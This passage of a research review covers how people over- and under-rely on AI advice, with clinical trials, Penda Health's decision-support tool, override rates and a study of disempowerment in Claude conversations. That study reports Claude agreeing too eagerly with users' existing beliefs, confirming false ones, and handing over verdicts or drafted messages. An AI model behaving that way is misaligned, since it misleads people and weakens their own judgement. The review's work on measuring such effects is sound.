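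Financial incentives made people with AI more accurate and led them to consult it less often when they had the choice. In the third experiment, they consulted it 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that incentives would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but they found no sign of this. Even when they could win or lose money, participants in the third experiment did much worse with AI, losing 6 cents per question compared with about half a cent without it.

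Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that following such poor advice cannot be sensible delegation. Participants had no obvious way to know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Someone who has never seen *Momo* may reasonably think an AI's answer is better than none. Fok and Weld judge reliance by what a person could know at the time, and by that standard some of these decisions were reasonable.

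The fall in right answers is stronger evidence of over-reliance. Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have got questions wrong that they could have answered correctly on their own.

The adviser was also unusually weak. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. No one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. Answering would often be the better choice in that case.

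### Agentic AI

Some language models can search medical guidelines, use clinical calculators and inspect parts of an image before they answer, and can show the user these steps. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined whether these abilities change which answers physicians trust. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases, mainly from medical exams and textbooks, and ranked answers from three models without knowing which model wrote each one. The models were OpenAI's o3 with tools (the agentic version), o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. Yan and colleagues counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance, and a right answer ranked second or third as aversion.

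| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 49 of about 205 wrong answers (23.9%) | 67 of about 245 wrong answers (27.4%) |
| Aversion | 5 of about 110 right answers (4.6%) | 37 of about 70 right answers (52.9%) |

The agentic version did significantly better on the two errors combined, but the difference in over-reliance alone is small enough to be chance.

The rankings are also poor evidence of what physicians would do. Physicians had to rank one answer first in every case, so if all three were wrong, they counted as over-relying on one of them even if they would have used none. Random ranking would put a third of each model's wrong answers first, more than the physicians did for either version of o3. If both versions were right, physicians could put only one first and counted as averse to the other. This may explain much of the 52.9%.

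### The effort of checking

One proposed cause of over-reliance is that checking advice takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. However, some may have noticed the errors but not bothered to fix them, rather than failing to check.

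A breast screening study gives more direct evidence about attention. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed readers also looked less often and more briefly when the AI had missed a cancer. Readers can check a mark by looking again at one spot, but checking an unmarked image means searching all of it, which the AI appears to have done already. The study was small, and its cases included unusually many AI errors.

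Sánchez suggests that the effort needed to check AI advice could also explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

### Fluent and confident wording

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond. Their results fit this idea, but the researchers did not test it, because they did not compare fluent answers with hesitant or clumsy ones. People may also have answered because they trusted the AI, or because having an answer available made it easier to respond.

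People can over-rely on advice even when it isn't fluently worded. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw only a suggested category, and it still had a large effect. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests that part of the problem is how people treat advice in general. Fluent wording could still make over-reliance worse, but showing this would require an experiment that changes the wording and keeps the advice the same.

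### Misjudged ability

People might defer too much to an AI if they underestimate their own ability, and too little if they overestimate it. In an experiment by He and colleagues, participants who overestimated their performance on logic questions relied too little on the AI. Overconfidence in their own ability therefore does not explain why people accept wrong advice, although overconfidence in the AI might.

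In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathology experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. That confidence may have led them to rely on the AI, or agreement with the AI may have made them more confident.

Actual skill also affects how often people follow wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which had AI marks on harmless features. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Novices may be right to give advice more weight because they know less themselves, but this also makes them more likely to be misled when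 the advice is wrong.

People can assess their own ability accurately and still rely on AI inappropriately. A tutorial by He and colleagues made participants' self-assessments more accurate, but those who had underestimated themselves then relied on the AI less appropriately. After learning that they were better at the task than they had thought, they may have assumed that they were also better than the AI.

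### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images. The limit did not make experts abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one more often, but those errors were larger under the limit. In these cases, the experts' average reliance score was 0.58 without the limit and 0.65 with it, where 1 means adopting the AI's estimate completely.

Some experiments found that people rely on AI advice more under time pressure, while others found that they rely on it less. Shaw and Nave found that people followed wrong advice with or without a time limit, and that correct advice made up for some of the accuracy they lost by hurrying. More time alone is therefore unlikely to stop people from following wrong advice, and in a busy clinic some extra reliance may be worthwhile if the system is accurate.

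### Explanations that persuade without informing

Explanations should help people notice wrong advice, but they can also make it more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases to diagnose. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five ranked diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

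| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

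Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column does not support this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. Some of the gain from the reasoning may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was more often right when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this, but the advantage was not significant on the cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format.

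The ranked list seems to have done the most harm. Doctors often compare several possible diagnoses, so a list may make its first entry look more carefully considered than it is. Radiologists followed the advice about as often when the explanation was wrong as when it was correct, which suggests that many did not use the explanation to check the diagnosis.

The physicians in Yan and colleagues' study also trusted reasoning that led to wrong answers. They judged the agentic version's reasoning trustworthy in 265 of the 315 cases, most often because it cited guidelines or research. Only about 110 of its answers were right, so at least 155 of those 265 cases (58%) had wrong answers.

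Showing a model's reasoning after its answer may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors first saw a model's answer and then its reasoning. When the answer was biased, seeing the reasoning did not undo the answer's effect on their diagnoses, although the estimates are too imprecise to show how large that effect was.

### Rejecting right advice

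People who rely too little on an accurate system can miss much of its benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to work with or without GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Sánchez reports that the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Some of them may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Others may have written poor prompts and never received the answer GPT-4 gave the researchers. Only dismissing correct suggestions is under-reliance as defined here, and the trial did not measure which problem was more common.

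People also often rely too little on human advisers. Rosbach and colleagues cite research showing that people move on average only about 30% of the way towards someone else's estimate, when moving halfway would usually be better. The pathology experts in their own study gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own estimates. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. But giving both estimates roughly equal weight can be the best use of advice, so the average weight alone does not show a bias.

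### Do these rates apply to systems that seldom err?

Advice was wrong in 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' main set, in half of the cases for the Pakistani physicians who received planted errors, and almost always in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a newer trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, also put errors into three of six cases. Such experiments could understate how often people accept wrong advice from an accurate system, because its users may stop checking. They could also overstate it, because no patient was at risk and participants often could not order another test or ask a colleague.

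Errors in studies may also differ from those in practice, because researchers choose which cases receive wrong advice, while a deployed system tends to fail on unfamiliar ones. If doctors also find these unfamiliar cases hard, they will be less able to recognise the mistake. They may find an error planted in an easy case much simpler to catch.

Even if people kept accepting wrong advice at the same rate, the total harm would fall as wrong advice became rarer. Suppose each piece of wrong advice lowers the chance of a right diagnosis by 29 percentage points, as estimated above for the Pakistani trial. If half of the advice is wrong, this leads to about 14 fewer right diagnoses per 100 cases. If 2% is wrong, it leads to about one fewer per 170 cases, and right advice in the other 98% could easily make up for that.

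Sánchez reports that in a large Swedish trial of breast screening, AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers and standard reading by two radiologists detected 73.8%, with the same rate of false alarms. But the trial compared whole screening procedures, so it does not show how often radiologists overlooked a cancer because the AI had missed it.

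## What can be learned from systems in everyday use?

When a system is in everyday use, its errors are real, its users are professionals who know the system, and a mistake can hurt someone. Most experiments on wrong advice lack these conditions. The records can also be very large. One study of an AI tool in Kenyan clinics covers almost 40,000 patient visits.

Hospital software seldom stores a doctor's first answer from before she saw the system's advice, and the right answer may also stay unknown. If a doctor and a system both judge a scan clear, the patient goes home, and a missed tumour may be found years later at another hospital. Researchers have therefore often used the override rate instead, which the software does record. It is the share of recommendations or alerts that users reject.

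### What override rates mean

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, cite a systematic review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of drug-safety alerts, depending on the study. Many people take such figures as a sign of alert fatigue, in which users stop paying attention because they see too many alerts. But the rate depends on the alerts as well as on the users:

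override rate = *qu* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *v*),

where *q* is the share of advice that is right, *u* is the share of right advice that users reject, and *v* is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Very different combinations of the three can produce the same rate, as these invented cases of 100 recommendations show.

| Situation | Right advice | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Override rate |
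|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor alerts, careful users | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Good alerts, users who dismiss nearly everything | 90 | 81 | 1 | 90% |
| Good alerts, careful users | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Good alerts, users who accept nearly everything | 90 | 9 | 9 | 10% |

A hospital that saw only a rate of 10% could not tell careful users from users with automation bias.

When a condition is rare, even skilled users of an accurate tool will override most of its alerts. Suppose 60 of 2,000 head scans show bleeding, and a tool flags 95% of the scans with bleeding and 5% of the others. The tool would flag 57 scans correctly and 97 wrongly, so a radiologist who judged every flag perfectly would override 63% of them.

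False alarms were the main complaint in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026), a survey of 65 radiologists. Only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. About half (50.8%) trusted the tool when it agreed with them, and 3.1% trusted it when it did not. If they act accordingly, the tool will mostly make them more confident in their readings and seldom lead them to correct one. The survey cannot show whether they are wrong to ignore the tool when it disagrees with them, because that depends on how often it is right in those cases.

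About a third of the radiologists felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool, so some may accept its advice for the same reason that Melissa Beebe followed her sepsis alert. Only four said they looked less carefully at scans the tool had marked as negative. But people may not notice or admit this, and the eye-tracking study of British breast screening found reduced searching that a survey could easily miss.

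Overrides also have different causes. Singh and colleagues distinguish five:

- **Context:** the clinician knows something that the system does not, for example that the patient has stopped taking a medicine.
- **Judgement:** she has the same information and disagrees.
- **Workflow:** she agrees but has no time to act on the advice during this visit.
- **Protocol:** a local rule requires something else.
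- **Capability:** she lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice.

In one example, a system recommends a heart-failure drug to three clinicians. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and accepts the recommendation. A nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. A third clinician accepts without much thought, as she does with 95% of recommendations. A count of two acceptances and one override would not show that only the experienced doctor assessed the advice.

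Singh and colleagues, who work for the company Altitude, propose training AI systems on clinicians' overrides, giving more weight to those by capable clinicians. Their paper describes the method but does not test it. An override shows a lack of capability only if the recommendation was right. A system that wrongly treated its recommendations as right could learn to give less weight to the clinicians who had noticed its mistakes.

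### What does a fall in overrides prove?

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new framework reduced the override rate for AI diagnoses from 87.64% to 33.29%. The study used 6,689 cardiovascular cases from the records of a Boston hospital. A language model proposed a diagnosis for each case and rated its own confidence and the clarity of its reasoning. A formula then accepted or "overrode" the diagnosis, with no clinician involved.

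For diagnoses with the clearest reasoning, the formula was

score = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × length.

Similarity measures how closely the diagnosis matches the one in the patient's record, and the length score favours diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. The formula accepts any diagnosis that scores at least 0.55. With maximum scores for confidence and length, a diagnosis with the lowest permitted similarity, 0.1, scores 0.5 + 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.73 and passes. The formula can accept a diagnosis that barely resembles the doctors' own because the model's confidence score is high.

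Yu and colleagues reached the lower override rate by adjusting the formula's settings and refining the model. The formula rejected only 1.7% of the diagnoses with the highest confidence, largely because it gives confidence the most weight. These results show only how the formula behaves, although the paper often presents them as evidence about clinicians' trust. Yu and colleagues plan to compare the formula's decisions with those of physicians in later work.

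A fall in how often clinicians override an AI's advice could have several causes. The hospital might have improved the advice or switched off its least useful alerts, which would help patients. Or it might have made the advice more persuasive or required a written justification for each override, and clinicians might then accept more wrong advice. To tell these cases apart, the hospital needs to know how much right and wrong advice clinicians rejected before and after the change.

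### Penda Health's AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, which sends the notes from a visit to an OpenAI language model and returns comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. Clinicians had to press a button to use the first version.

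Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that clinicians' use of an AI decision support tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. In interviews, some clinicians said they had at first doubted the tool or feared it would replace them. Their confidence grew with training, support from colleagues and improvements to the software. Clinicians rated 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. The study did not examine whether clinicians came to depend on the tool.

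These ratings provide little information about safety. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked for the tool's most detailed response. They judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained harmful recommendations, such as an unsuitable medicine.

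The reviewers could compare each clinician's notes from before and after the advice, which is unusual outside a laboratory. In 62% of visits, the clinician changed nothing in response to the tool. When the advice was harmful, clinicians fully or partly adopted it in 67 of 115 cases (58%). Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment with fictional patients accepted a similar share of wrong recommendations (half). In 118 visits, the advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes. Follow-up reviews found that the harmful recommendations had not injured any patient.

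In January 2025, Penda launched a version that checks the notes automatically. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and, for a serious one, a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in "shadow mode", checking the notes and logging its alerts without displaying them. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

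Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where at least one of the tool's final verdicts was red. At first, this share was 35–40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. If Penda had not also recorded the alerts hidden from the other group, it might have credited the tool with corrections that clinicians were making anyway. Penda then coached clinicians, told them how they ranked among their colleagues, and appointed a champion in each clinic. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

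Care also seems to have improved. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the period after the coaching began, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. But they judged written notes, so better record-keeping may explain part of the difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

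The share of visits left in red is still a risky target. The physicians found a significant diagnostic error in only 46% of the visits where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was red, so an ideal clinician would leave some visits in red. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool left no visits in red. Some of them may have corrected real problems every time, and others may have changed sound decisions to clear the alert.

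Clinicians with the tool also came to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits that started with a red verdict fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool trained clinicians to avoid common mistakes. But clinicians may also have learned to write notes that do not trigger alerts. Showing that they had gained a lasting skill would require testing them without the tool.

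*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients recover better when clinicians use AI. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool from April to July 2025. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was only large enough to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

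Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans but were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial offered no extra incentive to follow the tool, and this may have reduced the tool's effect.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these responses unjustified. At least 521 of those 716 involved rejecting some or all of the advice, since clinicians accepted it fully in only 195 cases. Under-reliance therefore seems to have been the main problem.

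The panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly because it had only the records. A clinician who skipped a test because the patient could not afford it would look careless unless she had recorded the reason. Singh and colleagues call this a context override.

In one review of Penda's tool, clinicians adopted most of the harmful advice, and in the other, the advice they resisted was mostly good. These findings are compatible, because people can both follow bad advice and resist good advice, and the reviews covered different versions of the tool. A manager who read only the first review would wrongly conclude that clinicians should trust the tool less, and one who read only the second would wrongly conclude that they should trust it more.

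### Looking for copied advice in doctors' notes

A trial in two Chinese hospitals tested for over-reliance without asking doctors for a first answer. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and sent the specialist a report with a suggested diagnosis. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot without staff support, use it with staff support, or not use it. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used it without staff support and 4.4 minutes when they had not used it.

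Tao and colleagues then trained a program to predict from a doctor's notes whether the patient had used the chatbot. It did little better than chance, which they call compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. The test can rule out wholesale copying of a distinctive style or of unusual diagnoses, but it is much less sensitive to occasional over-reliance. If 4% of reports were wrong and doctors copied half of those errors, only 2% of the notes would change, and the program would probably fail to detect it.

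### A judge with and without risk scores

Randomising whether the advice is shown can also help when the right answer is unknown. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether arrested people should have to post cash bail to go free before trial. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that a person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

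That result does not show whether the decisions were good. If the judge requires bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, shows that randomisation partly solves this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, with these invented results.

| | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
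| Released without bail, then arrested again | 150 | 155 |
| Released without bail, not arrested again | 550 | 565 |
| Had to post bail | 300 | 280 |

With the scores, the judge releases 5 more people who are then arrested again, which is one kind of error. The other kind is requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can count these people directly, but random assignment means that both groups contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble. If the judge releases 15 more of them without bail in the group with scores, she must require bail from 15 fewer. The scores therefore prevent 10 errors on balance, although the total number remains unknown. This calculation assumes that the scores affect defendants only through the judge's decision.

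In the real data, the scores did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. These results come from one court and one simple scoring tool, but the method would work for any system whose advice an organisation can withhold at random.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

People often talk to chatbots about choices that have no right answer, such as whether to leave a partner. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for signs that a conversation could weaken a person's autonomy. Most of their data came from 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

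They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Losing a skill counts only if she needs it for one of these. They rated each conversation for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- **Reality distortion potential:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example when Claude confirms that intelligence agencies are following her.
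- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgements to Claude, for example by asking whether her partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that express her values, for example by sending a break-up message that Claude wrote.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test for a four-level scale, since a model's "mild" counts as agreeing with a human's "moderate", and several of the main results depend on the distinction between those two levels.

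Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Rates this low are sensitive to mistakes by the model that rated the conversations. If it wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000, those errors would account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.076%.

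Personal topics carried more risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe risk of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. In the flagged conversations, Claude seldom invented false information. More often, it agreed too eagerly with what the user already believed, or gave a verdict or script the user had asked for, and users rarely pushed back.

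An interaction can have disempowerment potential without causing harm. A doctor's appointment has it by this definition, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. Sharma and colleagues separately looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). Some users said "it wasn't me" about messages that Claude had drafted.

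Sharma and colleagues found no case of distorted value judgements, but their method was very unlikely to detect one. It detects harm only if the user reveals it in the same conversation, and a person whose values have shifted may not know it. The researchers therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

To look for a trend, they rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and fell again towards the end. Sharma and colleagues consider several explanations:

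- **Topics:** people discussed more personal matters. This cannot be the whole explanation, because rates also rose within the high-risk topics.
- **Openness:** users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems.
- **Who gives feedback:** more vulnerable people may have started to rate conversations.
- **Fewer ordinary complaints:** as models improve, fewer people give a thumbs down for simple mistakes, so other conversations make up more of the sample.
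- **New models:** the rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it.

Under the fourth explanation, the flagged share could rise without any change in how people use Claude. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are flagged, and 400 of the others are complaints about simple mistakes. If better models reduce those complaints to 100, the total falls to 700 and the flagged share rises from 3% to 4.3%, although the number flagged is still 30.

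Users gave flagged conversations a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also higher where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but it was below average where they had acted against their values, probably because many of them had expressed regret. These ratings show that approval is a poor measure of safety, as do the 99.5% positive ratings at Penda. They do not prove that people like being disempowered, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

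Approval also matters because developers use such ratings to train models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how often replies were disempowering.

### What a deployer could log

A hospital or company that runs a system can collect much of what these studies lacked. In a small random share of cases, perhaps one in 20, it could ask users for a first answer before they see the advice. Asking in every case would take more time and change how people use the advice. Where users already write notes, the software can save a copy from just before the advice appears, as Penda's records allowed.

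A hospital can measure the effect of advice by hiding it in some cases, even without doctors' first answers. Suppose it hides the advice in one case in ten and later learns that the advice was wrong in 1,000 cases. If doctors made the same mistake as the system in 450 of the 900 cases with visible advice (50%) and in 30 of the 100 with hidden advice (30%), the advice raised the error rate by 20 percentage points, give or take about 10. The same comparison for cases with correct advice would show how much the system helps.

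Hiding good advice could harm patients, so a hospital should not hide urgent warnings. It can avoid most of the problem by running the system in shadow mode before launch, or by introducing it to randomly chosen staff first, as Penda did. Neither approach takes away anything patients would otherwise have had.

Later outcomes, such as biopsies and return visits, show whether the doctor or the system was right. They are a biased sample, though, because doctors order more tests when they suspect a problem or the system flags one. A hospital would therefore also need independent experts to review a random sample of cases in which the doctor and the system agreed that nothing was wrong.

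A useful log would also include the system's version, whether the user opened the advice, which parts she followed, and her reason for any override. Staff will give honest reasons only if they do not expect to be punished for them. If managers rank people by their override rate, as Penda ranked clinicians by visits left in red, staff have a reason to lower that rate whether or not the advice is right.

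Conversation logs seldom show whether a user acted on a chatbot's personal advice or came to regret it. To find out, a developer could ask users who agree to take part what they want before they receive advice on a major decision, then ask them some months later what they did and whether they still think it was right for them.

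## How can the effects of long use be isolated?

Suppose a hospital switches off a fracture-detection tool that its radiologists have used for years, and their accuracy falls from 82% to 70%. They may have lost some of their skill, or they may just be less accurate without the tool's help. The fall alone cannot show which, because a radiologist who had used the tool for only one morning would probably also do worse without it.

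To isolate the effects of long use, a hospital would need to take an AI tool away from radiologists who have used it for years and compare them with similar radiologists who never had it. Both groups would be working without the tool, so its absence could not explain a difference between them. If the tool was originally assigned at random, the likely explanation would be the years of use.

In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) names both quantities in a proposal for testing AI fact-checking tools. The "tool-removal cost" compares people who have the tool now with people who don't but have the same history of using it. Despite its name, it measures how much the tool currently helps, not how much skill anyone has lost. The "epistemic transfer effect" compares people with different histories on a later test that they all take without the tool.

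### Four effects of assistance

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that describe how a tool's impact changes with use. Let *Y*(past, now) be the average accuracy on a given date, where 1 means with assistance and 0 means without. For example, *Y*(1, 0) is the accuracy of people who had assistance on every earlier case and have just lost it. These figures are invented.

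| | Without assistance now | With assistance now |
|---|---|---|
| Never assisted before | *Y*(0, 0) = 75% | *Y*(0, 1) = 85% |
| Always assisted before | *Y*(1, 0) = 70% | *Y*(1, 1) = 82% |

| Effect | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global: constant assistance compared with none | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | +7 points |
| Immediate: assistance for the first time | *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | +10 points |
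| Habituation: long-term users compared with first-time users | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1) | −3 points |
| Skilling: long-term users who lose the tool compared with people who never had it | *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0) | −5 points |

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, here 10 − 3 = 7. The tool still helps the radiologists, though less than it helps a newcomer, and their unaided skill has fallen. When the hospital switches the tool off, accuracy drops by 12 points, of which five are lost skill and seven are the benefit the tool had added. Attributing the whole drop to deskilling would overstate the loss of skill more than twofold, while measuring only assisted accuracy would miss it entirely.

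A fall in skill does not by itself mean that the hospital should drop the tool. If the tool is unavailable for a share *s* of cases, average accuracy is (82 − 12*s*)%, which stays above 75% unless the tool is unavailable for more than 58% of cases. The skill may still be worth protecting, since some of the 3-point habituation loss may come from the radiologists now catching fewer of the tool's mistakes.

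The habituation effect is the difference between how much the tool helps long-term users and how much it helps first-time users on the same date. Comparing long-term users with their own first day would also count changes unrelated to habit, such as a change in the mix of patients, or radiologists all becoming more experienced and so needing the tool less. Suppose the tool added 12 points when the hospital introduced it and adds 7 for the same users now. If it adds 10 for a newcomer today, then habituation accounts for 3 of the 5 lost points and other changes account for 2.

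If a tool does harm at first but helps experienced users, Wang and Baiocchi suggest that people practise with it before using it on real patients, or that the developer make it easier to learn. If the benefit shrinks with use, they suggest refresher training, or having the tool give advice only on the cases where people need it most. Researchers can't infer the cause of the habituation effect from its size, though. Accuracy could fall by 3 points because people accept more wrong advice or because they ignore more right advice. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find the cause. A hospital that records users' first answers could also check how they respond to right and wrong advice.

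The skilling effect is similarly ambiguous. Wang and Baiocchi define it at the first decision after the tool is gone, when a radiologist may do badly because the change has unsettled her. Trattner therefore recommends waiting, for example 7 to 14 days, and then testing people on new cases so that they cannot rely on memory. But a radiologist who works unaided during the wait may regain some of her skill before the test. Testing both immediately and after the wait would show how much of the loss is temporary.

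### Staggered starts and stops

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge trial. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, groups receive an intervention one after another until everyone has it. The double version adds groups that start with the tool and lose it one after another, as well as one group that always has it and one that never does. Chance decides who joins which group. With four periods, the schedule looks like this:

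| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assisted | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Never assisted | – | – | – | – |
| Starts in period 2 | – | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Starts in period 3 | – | – | Tool | Tool |
| Starts in period 4 | – | – | – | Tool |
| Stops in period 2 | Tool | – | – | – |
| Stops in period 3 | Tool | Tool | – | – |
| Stops in period 4 | Tool | Tool | Tool | – |

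In period 3, the never-assisted group and the group that starts in period 4 have not yet had the tool. Comparing them with the group that has just started gives the immediate effect, and comparing them with the group that has just stopped gives the skilling effect. The always-assisted group and the group that stops in period 4 have had the tool throughout. Comparing them with the never-assisted people gives the global effect, and comparing them with the group that has just started gives the habituation effect.

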